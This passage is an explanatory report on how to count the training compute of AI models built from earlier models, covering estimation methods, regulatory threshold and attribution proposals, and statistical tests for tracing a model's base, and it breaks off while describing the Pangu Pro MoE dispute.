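# Counting the training compute of AI models built from earlier models

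## Background: training compute and models that start from other models

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Researchers use training compute to compare models, and some laws in Europe and the United States use it to determine which developers have extra duties. The figure has one fairly natural meaning for a model that starts from random numbers, but its meaning is less clear for the many models that start from another model.

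Suppose a developer downloads a model that took 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, then trains it further with another 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The training compute of the resulting model can correctly be counted as either the 2 × 10²³ FLOP the developer used or the total of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is six times as much.

Composer 2, a model from the coding tool Cursor (since renamed Grok Build), started from Kimi K2.5, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi, and that Cursor vice president Lee Robinson put the base model's share of the compute at about a quarter. The successor, Composer 2.5, started from the same Kimi model, and Cursor's product page, *Composer*, puts the share from Cursor's own training at 85%. Both percentages must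 be shares of a total that includes Moonshot's training, so Cursor used roughly three times as much compute as Moonshot for the first model and nearly six times as much for the second.

### Weights, checkpoints and stages of training

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that set how strongly the parts of a neural network act on one another. There are often billions of them. Weights make up nearly all of a model's parameters, and people use the two words interchangeably when describing a model's size. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The weights start out random and come to hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the trained weights can continue training from them.

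A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Training can resume or branch off from a checkpoint, which may have been saved before the end of a run. For example, Cursor trained extra layers to make Composer 2 respond faster. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding them to a checkpoint from the middle of an earlier training stage.

Developers usually divide training into pretraining and post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining as the first and most compute-intensive stage, in which a model is trained on a huge and varied body of data over weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model. It includes fine-tuning on smaller, chosen datasets and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The report calls post-training "moderately compute-intensive". This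 is usually accurate, but for Composer 2.5, the training done after the starting model was downloaded used more compute than all the training before it.

In this report, "base model" means the earlier model whose weights a later model starts from, even if that earlier model has already been through post-training. Many writers, including Bengio and colleagues, instead use the term for the model that pretraining produces.

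### Two ways to estimate training compute

Developers sometimes publish a compute figure. When they don't, outsiders estimate it, and the two standard methods appear in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to a research organisation's database of AI models. The first method counts operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each training token. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which computes how each weight should change, takes about twice as much compute, or 4 FLOP. If the model trains on the same data more than once, every repeat adds to the token count.

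For a hypothetical model with 20 billion parameters trained on 8.33 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (20 × 10⁹) × (8.33 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so this could be the model the developer downloaded above.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula should count only the active parameters, which are the ones each token passes through. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with pools of smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a layer with 128 experts, of which each token uses four. Each token uses about 3% of the experts but a larger share of the model, because it also passes through the attention layers and other shared parts.

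Using total instead of active parameters can greatly overstate training compute. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that the older Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with active parameters and 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with total parameters, more than thirty times as much.

The second method starts from the hardware:

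training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations per second a chip can perform in theory. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI estimates utilisation at around 30–50% for large runs.

Say that the developer in the example did the further training on 512 Nvidia H100 chips over 11.5 days. The H100's peak is 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format BF16, a figure that appears in *RedWhale* (2024), a paper on adapting a language model to Korean. At 40% utilisation:

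512 × 993,600 seconds × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP

The first method can check this estimate. It gives the same figure for a 20-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.67 trillion tokens, so if the developer reports a token count far from that, one of the inputs is wrong. Utilisation is usually the least certain input. At 30% the estimate falls to 1.5 × 10²³, and at 50% it rises to 2.5 × 10²³. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can for this reason.

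Neither method is exact. The factor of 6 leaves out the part of the attention mechanism where the work per token grows with the length of the text, so it underestimates the compute for training on very long documents. The formula is even less accurate for reinforcement learning, where the model first writes answers and then learns from them. The writing takes roughly another 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, and counting only the tokens in the learning step leaves this out. An estimate from chip-time includes it, but only if it covers all the chips. Cursor, for example, ran the writing and the learning on separate groups of workers.

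Even the best estimates in Epoch AI's database, labeled "Confident", have a margin of error of a factor of three in either direction. This can matter a good deal for a model built on another developer's model, because the developer knows its own chip-hours but often has only an outside estimate for the base model. In the example, a factor-of-three error in the base model's 1.0 × 10²⁴ would be several times larger than the compute used for all the further training.

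### Ways to start from earlier weights

The most direct way to build on an earlier model is continued pretraining, in which a developer trains the existing model on a large new body of data, using broadly the same method as the original pretraining. Cursor did this to Kimi K2.5 with data that was mostly code, then ran a large round of reinforcement learning.

Sometimes the original developer does the further training and releases the result as a new version. For example, Kimi Team made Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images, about as many tokens as K2 was originally trained on. The new name and version number give little indication of how much of the training is new.

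Other methods change the model's architecture. Upcycling turns a dense model into a mixture-of-experts model by copying its layers into several experts, adding a router and continuing training. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) describes such a model by the number of training tokens in each of two stages, before and after conversion. The compute formula has to be applied to each stage separately because conversion changes the number of active parameters. Growing makes a trained model wider or deeper and continues training at the larger size. Pruning removes parts of a trained model, and developers usually train the remainder to recover lost performance.

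Merging combines the weights of several trained models into one, for example by averaging them. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that merging involves no training of its own. The merged model inherits from every model that went into it, so it can have a long training history but require almost no new compute.

### A family of models as a graph

All these cases can be drawn as a graph in which each checkpoint is a point and each stretch of training is an arrow from the weights it started with to the weights it produced. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses a version of this graph in which a pretrained model is the root and every other model has exactly one parent, so the family forms a tree.

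Counting compute requires two changes to that version. First, each arrow needs to show the FLOP spent on that stretch of training, and pretraining needs its own arrow, from random weights to the first trained model. Second, a model must be able to have more than one parent. Merged models do by definition, and they are common enough that *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), which maps 143 models in the family of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-7B, gives them their own category. Kimi K2.5 is not usually considered a merged model, but it also has two parents, because its language part comes from Kimi K2 and its image-processing part started from SigLIP.

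The developer's model from the opening looks like this:

random weights → (1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP) → base model → (2 × 10²³ FLOP) → new model

Three quantities can now be read off the graph for the new model:

- Added compute is the compute spent after the model took over the base model's weights: 2 × 10²³ FLOP.
- Inherited compute is the compute that had already gone into those weights: 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
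- Lineage compute is the two together, with every stretch of training that fed into the final weights counted once: 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If A(m) is the set of all arrows that lie on some path to model m, and c(e) is the compute on arrow e, then the lineage compute of m is the sum of c(e) over every e in A(m). A set contains each arrow only once, so the total counts a shared ancestor's compute only once. This matters when two branches of the same family merge, but not in a plain chain like the one above.

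Whether compute counts as added or inherited depends on where one draws the line between the old model and the new. If a third party downloads the new model and trains it again, all 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP becomes inherited compute, including the 2 × 10²³ FLOP previously counted as added. The same applies to the Kimi models. By the formula, K2's pretraining and the main stage of K2.5's further training each come to about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For K2.5, the pretraining is inherited compute and the further training is most of the added compute, but for Composer 2 both are inherited.

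Lineage compute leaves out work that never reached the final weights, such as failed runs, small-scale experiments and sibling models. This matches the usual measure of training compute, which Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains is the FLOP needed to train the final version of a system, and is less than the total compute the developer used for research.

Researchers who build on earlier models already have to choose between these totals. *μpscaling small models* (2026) tests a method for growing trained networks. In one small experiment, the original network took 740 trillion FLOP to train, and the enlarged one then needed 598 trillion more to match a network of the same size trained from scratch. The paper's main comparison leaves out the 740 trillion, on the grounds that people can download trained models for free. It also reports the full 1,338 trillion,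 but calls that accounting valid only when someone trains the small network solely to enlarge it once. This is a reasonable way to count the compute a user of the method needs, but it doesn't settle how much training went into the enlarged network. Neither total measures how much from-scratch training the inherited part is equivalent to.

### Inheriting weights and learning from outputs

A model can also learn from another model without taking any of its weights. In distillation, a "student" model trains to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", usually a larger and more capable model. If the student starts from random weights, no arrow runs from the teacher to the student, and the student's inherited compute is zero. If the student starts from another pretrained model, it inherits that model's compute but none of the teacher's.

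*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* draws the line elsewhere and counts the teacher as a parent, which suits its purpose of tracing what a model depends on. Distillation can also pass on a good deal of ability with very little training. Bengio and colleagues cite work that fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from stronger ones. A count that follows only inherited weights omits the teacher's compute, so it understates the compute needed to produce such a student.

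This report counts an earlier model's training compute if a new model started from its weights, but not if the new model only learned from its outputs. It would be hard to set a cutoff for counting outputs, because text written by AI models is all over the web. Almost any new model therefore learns something from older ones, and nobody could say what share of each older model's compute to count. Whether a model started from a given checkpoint has a definite answer, even when outsiders don't know it.

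A reader cannot tell from the word "distillation" alone whether a model also inherited weights, because the two kinds of borrowing often occur together. For example, a developer may prune a large model and then train the smaller one to imitate the original, so that the smaller model both inherits weights and learns from outputs. The teacher may also be the same model as the student. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a training step in which the teacher was the model itself with a hint added to its input. Composer 2.5 started from the weights of Kimi K2.5, so its inherited compute comes from that model, and the step with the hint counts as added compute.

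## Deciding which total answers the question

People usually use a model's training compute to estimate something harder to observe, such as what a developer spent or how capable the model is likely to be. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give both uses as reasons why the figure suits regulation. More compute tends to mean a more capable and therefore riskier model, and it also costs more, so a high threshold spares small companies. The same total can be used for both estimates when one company trained the model from random weights. When a second developer builds on those weights, the new model's abilities depend on the training both developers did, but the second developer paid only for the training it added.

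### One model, several answers

Suppose a twelve-person company downloads an open model that a much larger company trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The small company adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, mostly continued pretraining on medical text. Researchers estimate that training a model from random weights to match the new one on medical tasks would take 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose also that a law sets extra duties for models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

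| What someone wants to know | What to use | Result for the new model | Above 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much computing the small company paid for | Added compute | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No |
| How much training went into the weights | Lineage compute | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |
| How much from-scratch training would match its performance | From-scratch equivalent | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No |
| Who should carry the legal duties | A rule of attribution | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule |

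Added compute is the right figure for questions about cost. Heim and Koessler put the price of 10²⁵ FLOP at about $7 million, assuming cheap chip rental. At that rate, the small company would have paid $1.4 million and the large one $6.3 million. The $1.4 million figure is the relevant one for judging whether other small companies could afford to do the same.

For questions about ability, the from-scratch equivalent is the better measure in principle, but it has to be estimated, whereas lineage compute can be added up from records. Lineage compute can overstate ability, as it does here, because some of the original training, such as training on computer code, does little for medical tasks. It can also understate ability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that techniques applied after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Epoch AI's *Three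 issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes more generally that different uses of compute contribute unequally to capabilities. Even so, lineage compute is usually a much better guide to ability than added compute, which does not reflect what the base model had already learned.

These figures are easy to mix up when the models are real. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the information company Thomson Reuters built on Alibaba's open Qwen3.5-397B, with a technical team of at most three dozen people. The final training run took three weeks, cost under $450,000 and used about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. On the team's own set of benchmarks, many of them legal, Thomson averaged 78.5%, compared with 73.0% for the Qwen model and 79.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the comparison.

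Chen and colleagues describe the 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP as Thomson's "end-to-end training compute" and conclude from it that the model is well below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which stricter European duties begin. They also report 5.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP for an earlier stage in which they adjusted the model's values, about a thousandth of the main figure. But they give no figure for Qwen's own training, which probably used more compute than everything they added.

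Thomson probably stays below 10²⁵ FLOP even with Qwen's training included. The "A17B" in the base model's name, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, means 17 billion active parameters, so each trillion tokens of pretraining took about 10²³ FLOP. For the lineage total to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, Alibaba would have needed roughly 94 trillion tokens, more than six times what Kimi Team used to pretrain Kimi K2. If Alibaba used as many tokens as Kimi Team did, the inherited compute would be about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or three times what the Thomson team added.

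Added compute also measures only part of what a project cost. Chen and colleagues estimate that developing Thomson cost about $40 million in total, most of it for research, infrastructure and experiments that they can reuse. The final run accounts for about 1% of the total.

### Counting everything in the final weights

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium that works on AI safety standards, set out rules for measuring training compute in a May 2024 *Issue Brief*. When a developer combines several separately trained models and then trains the result further, the Forum would treat the outcome as one model and count all the computation used to produce it. It would leave out discarded branches, on the grounds that the final model does not explicitly include information from them.

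The brief has no rule for open models, or for the simpler case of a model built on just one other. But the Forum's reason for omitting discarded branches also supports counting a base model, because the new model does contain what the base model learned. On this reading, the small company's medical model's total training compute is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, starts from a similar default. It proposes counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's weights, unless a clear criterion excludes it. The main reason given is that training methods change fast, so a regulator who listed the methods that count would have to keep revising the list.

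Adding up the compute of all the constituent models can greatly exaggerate the abilities of the final model. Suppose ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, are combined into one mixture-of-experts model. Their compute adds up to 10²⁶ FLOP, but the ten have probably learned many of the same things, so the combination is unlikely to match a single model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues, who raise this example, recommend using the compute of the largest constituent in such cases.

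They admit that this could let a developer hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. For example, one model of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and nine of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP add up to 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the total under the largest-constituent rule would be 9 × 10²⁴. As a measure of ability, the sum is probably too high and the largest constituent too low. The dispute doesn't affect the medical model, which has only one base model, so the largest constituent and the sum are the same. The later training presumably adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP either way.

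A different objection does apply to the medical model, which is that counting the base model attributes $7.7 million worth of computing, most of it bought by another company, to a team that spent $1.4 million. That would be a serious error in a measure of spending, but lineage compute describes the weights, which are the same whoever paid for them. The objection has more force against a law that bases the duties of whoever trained the model last directly on the total.

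The Forum also wants to limit how many models developers must report. If several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, a developer would report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months. The Forum argues that assessing every variant would be extremely expensive and add little information.

The best-variant rule works well when one company makes all the variants, which seems to be the case the Forum has in mind. It works less well for an open base model. If ten companies each build a derivative above the threshold, it isn't clear which of them has to report, and none can test the others' unreleased models. An easy fix is for each company to report the best variant it made itself. A harder problem is that the best variant overall may not be the most dangerous one. The Forum notes that variants can have "qualitatively different capabilities", and it leaves developers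 free to report other variants that seem important. Neither problem affects the count, because the rule only determines which models a developer reports.

### Leaving out what anyone can download

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, reach nearly the opposite answer on open models. They start from all the compute a project used, while the Forum counts only the compute that produced the final weights. They then subtract the compute used to create open resources that already existed, and the compute for any work done only to reduce risks to society. The medical model's total would be 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, plus any compute the small company used for experiments and failed runs.

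They give two reasons for leaving out open resources. First, records of where these resources came from are poor, so developers often can't say how much compute went into them. Second, open resources give every developer the same baseline. Anyone can use the large company's model without training anything, so its compute doesn't distinguish one developer from another.

Casper and colleagues suggest an exception for a developer's own recent open releases, giving six months as an example of "recent". Without such an exception, a company could openly release a half-finished model and then restart its count from zero.

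This makes sense for measuring a developer's effort, but much less sense for measuring a model's abilities, because a strong derivative can look small. If the large company had done the medical training itself, three months after releasing the base model, the count under the exception would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. When the small company does the same training, the count is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even though the weights are identical. Without counting its experiments, Thomson would also be a small model, despite scoring within a point of Claude Opus 4.8 on its developers' benchmarks.

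Defenders of the exclusion can reply that the base model had already been released, that the small company made only the changes that separate the new model from it, and that a regulator who cares about the base model's abilities should examine that model on release. This reply is good if someone did examine the base model, but in the invented case nobody had to, because it was below the threshold. Casper and colleagues leave open the case where the base model is already above the threshold and its derivatives, which could be more capable still, count as small.

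The open models that developers start from are also improving. Chen and colleagues describe the one they used as broadly comparable to the frontier of November 2025. As open models improve, the same amount of added compute produces a more capable derivative, so a fixed threshold on added compute would let through increasingly capable models. Casper and colleagues want thresholds to be updated regularly, which would help, but a regulator would have to lower a threshold on added compute whenever a much better open model appeared.

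Their point about poor records is harder to answer. If the estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the base model is accurate to within a factor of three, the true figure is between 3 × 10²⁴ and 2.7 × 10²⁵. With the added training, the lineage total is between 5 × 10²⁴ and 2.9 × 10²⁵. The threshold falls inside that range, so the small company couldn't tell whether the law applied to it. A researcher comparing models can report the range, but a company facing legal duties needs a definite answer. Excluding the base model would give it one, even though zero is certainly wrong as a figure for that model's compute and their principles allow reasonable estimates elsewhere.

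### Counting only the large pretraining run

Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining, which they describe as the large training run. A model that starts from someone else's weights then has the same total as its base model, and the later developer has nothing to measure. If the small company's work counts as fine-tuning, the medical model's total is the base model's 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Part of their case is practical. Developers fine-tune the same pretrained model many times, often outside the company that made it. If each developer had to measure the compute again, and perhaps also report it and repeat the safety evaluations, each would face a heavy burden, and many more companies would be regulated. Heim and Koessler also expected little loss of accuracy, because they estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pretraining compute. The largest share they knew of was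 about 14%, apart from a small robotics model where it was about 200%.

They also have a more theoretical reason. Scaling laws, the empirical relationships between compute and performance, use pretraining compute, and nobody had established that adding fine-tuning compute would predict performance better. The same doubt applies to lineage compute. If one developer trains a model on general text and another then trains it on medical text, their combined compute may not predict performance as well as the same amount used in a single planned run.

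Later training has grown the most since 2024. It used roughly as much compute as the original pretraining for Kimi K2.5 and far more for Composer 2.5. A rule that ignores later training could miss most of the compute in such a model. The total under this rule also depends on whether continued pretraining counts as pretraining. If it does, the medical model's total is almost 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 9 × 10²⁴, so that choice would determine whether the model crossed the threshold.

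Heim seems to have changed his view on this point. The 2025 study he co-wrote with Erben supports counting post-training by default. It cites DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used about 20% of its compute in post-training. He and Erben write that they probably wouldn't have anticipated such a shift a year earlier.

A weaker version of the argument about burden still holds. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of total training compute, unless the regulator asks about them. This would exempt nearly everyone who does ordinary fine-tuning but still cover a model like Composer 2.5. For inherited weights, the 20% allowance would have to apply to all training since the last full count, whoever did it. Otherwise, five developers in a row could each add 15% to the compute of the model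 they received and call their own contribution minor, even though the total would double.

Heim and Koessler's original proposal includes a partial safeguard against the same problem. They would repeat capability evaluations on enhanced versions of a model periodically, and whenever an enhanced version amounts to a new model family. These tests could reveal a large improvement that the compute figure misses. But someone has to be responsible for running them, and if the base model is open, that person may have no connection to the original developer.

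### Separating the count from the duties

Much of the disagreement over small teams whose models have large compute totals goes away if the law separates the compute count from responsibility for the model. A regulator can record 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the medical model and still decide that the small company has few obligations, or that the two companies have different ones.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) sets out options for assigning duties when one developer modifies another's model. One option is to regulate the downstream developers directly. They know what they changed, but they may lack the access or information to find and fix risks in the underlying model. They are also numerous and varied, so uniform rules could burden many who pose little risk.

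Lawmakers could instead require the original developer to guard against harmful modifications. Original developers are fewer and usually have more resources, but they can't foresee everything that others will do with a model. Strict duties might also push them to forbid harmless changes. Another option is to issue voluntary guidance and clarify how existing liability law applies, which adds little burden but may not reduce the risks enough.

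Williams and colleagues favour guidance for both original developers and downstream modifiers, and some duties on original developers. They want lawmakers to monitor downstream modifiers and be ready to add targeted duties where modifiers can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. This seems sensible, partly because compute is a poor guide to some of the risks. A downstream modifier can undo a model's safety training, perhaps with very little compute, and neither added nor lineage compute would reveal that change.

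A rule of attribution can still use compute, often as a ratio. The test in the European Commission's guidelines, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) summarises them, is whether a modifier used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The small company used 22%, so it would fall short. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes using changes in the model's behaviour instead. Behavioural change is closer to what regulators care about, but a developer can't measure it before training.

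If a ratio is the only test, a model's lineage total can pass the threshold without any company having extra duties. The large company stopped at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the invented law's threshold, and the small company added less than a third of that amount. Neither would have extra duties, although a single company that did all the same training would. A law could close this gap by giving the duties to whichever company takes the lineage total over the threshold, here the small company. For that to work, the law would probably also have to require the large company to share its compute figure and safety test results.

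## Establishing what a model was built from

Counting inherited compute requires knowing which model, if any, the weights came from. Overlooking a base model leaves its whole training run out of the total, which can be a larger error than any in the compute formula. It would leave out about a quarter of Composer 2's lineage compute and probably most of Thomson's.

It makes sense to start with what the developer has published about the model, since this is the easiest evidence to check. Licences and repository files come next, then the architecture and tokenizer, and finally statistical comparisons of weights or outputs. These comparisons take more work, but they don't depend on the developer's candour.

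### What developers disclose

Developers may state what a model was built from in its model card (a short document published alongside the model), technical report or launch announcement. A useful disclosure names the exact checkpoint, since a model fresh from pretraining and its post-trained version took different amounts of compute to train. The Thomson team named its base model, and Kimi Team said that K2.5 continued from K2.

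Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, point out that Alibaba's technical report doesn't make clear whether Qwen2.5-7B continued from the older Qwen2-7B or was trained from scratch. Qwen2.5-7B is the root of the 143-model family mentioned earlier, so the lineage total of every model in that family is uncertain too.

It is harder to tell what a closed model was built from. Outsiders can't compare the weights of the main models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the only good evidence of whether a new version started from an old one may be a sentence in its model card, if the developer included one.

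A claim that a model was trained "from scratch" may cover only some of the model's components. This was one issue in a January 2026 argument over South Korea's national model project, in which one entrant had used a vision encoder, the component that processes images, from another model. A language model can start from random weights even if its vision encoder does not. Only the encoder's earlier training is then inherited compute, so it is better to ask about each component separately.

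A base model can go unmentioned for a long time, as happened with Cursor's models. Cursor didn't say in its October 2025 announcement of Composer 1 whether the model was built from an existing one. When asked on the forum Hacker News whether Composer was a fine-tune of an open model, a Cursor researcher answered that the company's "primary focus is on RL post-training", which could be true whether or not it was.

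Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, again without naming a base. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026), the base became known after Kimi employees examined the model. eWeek instead credits users who noticed references to Kimi, and both accounts may be right. In a public post on March 20, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Moonshot AI congratulated Cursor and confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. It added that Cursor was using Kimi K2.5 under an authorised commercial partnership, through the hosting company Fireworks. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger then called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base next time.

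So the base became public knowledge within days, and the confirmation came from the companies involved rather than from a statistical test. The original developer is often worth asking, because it may know who has licensed its model and has less reason than the later developer to keep quiet.

### Licences, files and architecture

A model's repository may name the base model in its metadata, and its licence may carry over terms from an earlier model. These are good leads, but they can be missing or wrong, because the person who uploads a model usually fills them in. Copyright notices in the code need more care because they only show who wrote the code. A developer can use someone else's code to train entirely new weights, and the resulting model then inherits no training compute from the earlier one.

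The configuration files give the number of layers, the width of each layer and the size of the vocabulary. If all three match an earlier model, that model is an obvious candidate for the starting point, but a match is weak evidence because developers copy successful designs. For *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues collected 21 models that all use the architecture of Meta's Llama-7B but came from six separate training runs, each with its own random starting weights.

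A mismatch in architecture or tokenizer doesn't rule out inheritance either. Upcycling and pruning both change the architecture. SOLAR-10.7B, for example, has 48 layers because its developers joined the first 24 layers of Mistral-7B to a copy of that model's last 24. A developer can also replace the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and keep all the old weights except the table of token vectors.

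### Testing the weights

If the weights of both models are available, a statistical test can usually detect a relationship between them. Zhu and colleagues test whether two models started from separate sets of random weights. If they did, the models count as independent, even if both were trained on the same data or one was trained on the other's outputs. The test therefore suits a compute count that includes the training behind inherited weights but excludes distillation.

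Their basic test relies on the order of a network's hidden units. Each block of a language model contains thousands of these units, and their order is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with their connections, leaves the model's outputs unchanged. In a model trained from random weights, chance determines which unit ends up in which position. Further training changes the units but generally leaves them where they are, so a derived model keeps its ancestor's order. The test has four steps:

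1. In each block of both models, take the list of weights leading into every hidden unit.
2. Measure how similar each unit in the first model is to each unit in the second, and find the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity.
3. Check how closely the pairing follows the original order, with unit 1 matched to unit 1, unit 2 to unit 2 and so on. Convert the result into a p-value, which is the probability of a pairing at least that orderly if the models were unrelated.
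4. Combine the p-values from all the blocks into one.

The 21 models form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related, and the test gave extremely small p-values for all 69. The p-value for Llama 2 and its derivative Code Llama was too small for a standard 64-bit number to represent, while the p-value for Llama 2 and the original Llama, which Meta trained separately, was 0.60. A cutoff of 0.01 would give a false positive for about one unrelated pair in a hundred. The p-values for related pairs are so far below 0.01 that an investigator can use a much stricter cutoff and still detect them.

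The test also identified Llemma, a mathematics model, as a descendant of Llama 2, despite 750 billion tokens of further training, or 37.5% of Llama 2's own training budget. To check for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The p-values were distributed roughly as chance would predict.

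Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the basic test by shuffling the hidden units after training. Zhu and colleagues therefore made a second version. Each unit in these blocks receives two separate sets of weights, so the test pairs the two models' units twice, once using the signals from each set, and checks whether the pairings agree. Shuffling moves both sets together, so it doesn't change whether they agree. This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its scores for the 141 unrelated pairs of models were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be, and its scores for the related pairs were close to zero. It also works on models of different sizes.

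Investigators can also test individual components. Zhu and colleagues traced each layer of Llama 3.2-3B to the layer of Llama 3.1-8B it came from. They also found that StripedHyena-Nous-7B, whose architecture differs from Mistral-7B's, probably shares Mistral's token vectors and some of its attention weights. In a case like that, only some of the new model's weights come from the old one.

Zhang and Goldstein's newer test compares two models' tables of token vectors. It finds the rotation that best aligns one table with the other, then calculates how likely such a good fit would be by chance. The test correctly classified every pair in LeaFBench, a benchmark of known relationships, and also detected upcycled and pruned models. To check whether it still worked after a change of tokenizer, Zhang and Goldstein replaced a small Qwen model's tokenizer, gave the model blank token vectors, and continued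 training. The test found no significant link after 1.64 billion tokens, but it found an overwhelming one by 3.28 billion, because the new vectors had come to fit the old weights.

A positive result isn't enough to settle the compute count, because it doesn't show which model came first or whether both came from a third. Zhang and Goldstein say that their method can't yet reconstruct such family trees. They also count two models as related if both started from the same random numbers, even if they shared no training and the inherited compute is therefore zero. Release dates and training records are needed to determine the rest, including which checkpoint the later developer used.

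### Testing with queries alone

When the weights are secret, an investigator can only compare the models' outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for this situation. It requires a suspect model, one or more candidate parents and a set of control models known not to be the parent.

1. Write a large number of short, random prompts that have no obvious next word.
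2. Give every prompt to every model and record the first token of each answer.
3. Calculate how often the suspect agrees with each candidate and each control.
4. Name the closest candidate as the parent only if its agreement rate is significantly higher than those of all the other models, after a correction for making many comparisons.

Suppose a suspect model agrees with a candidate parent on 520 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 430. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tries, so the candidate passes the test. If the closest control had agreed on 510, the test would not have identified a parent.

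Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. One had 100 models derived from 10 pretrained models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The other had 383 derived models and 57 pretrained ones, all with under 1 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the parents the test identified were correct. The test found the parent for 89% of the derived models in the first collection and 82% in the second.

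Using more prompts identified more parents but also produced more false positives, because the test began to pick up slight similarities between unrelated models. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, 55% of the named parents were correct in the first collection and fewer than 10% in the second, which contained many specialised models. If all the controls are general chatbots, a coding model will look like the child of almost any other coding model.

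These error rates probably don't carry over to the models that matter most for compute counts. Nikolić and colleagues tested nothing above 4 billion parameters, and they warn that heavy further training can erase the similarity the test measures. The test could therefore miss a model like Composer 2, whose further training used more compute than the training of the model it was built from. They also didn't test it against developers who deliberately disguise a model's outputs.

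Models can also produce similar outputs without sharing weights. A distilled model may often agree with its teacher. A positive result from queries is therefore a good reason to ask the developer questions, but not enough by itself to add a base model's compute to the total. Related models can also produce dissimilar outputs. Zhu and colleagues found that Code Llama's outputs differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than the outputs of two unrelated models did.

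### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, on June 30, 2025. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), which accused Huawei of having upcycled the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The paper used a much simpler measure than the tests above. For each layer, it calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each of the four attention matrices. This gave four curves per model, showing how the spread of the weights changes from the first layer to the last. It then correlated the two models' curves.

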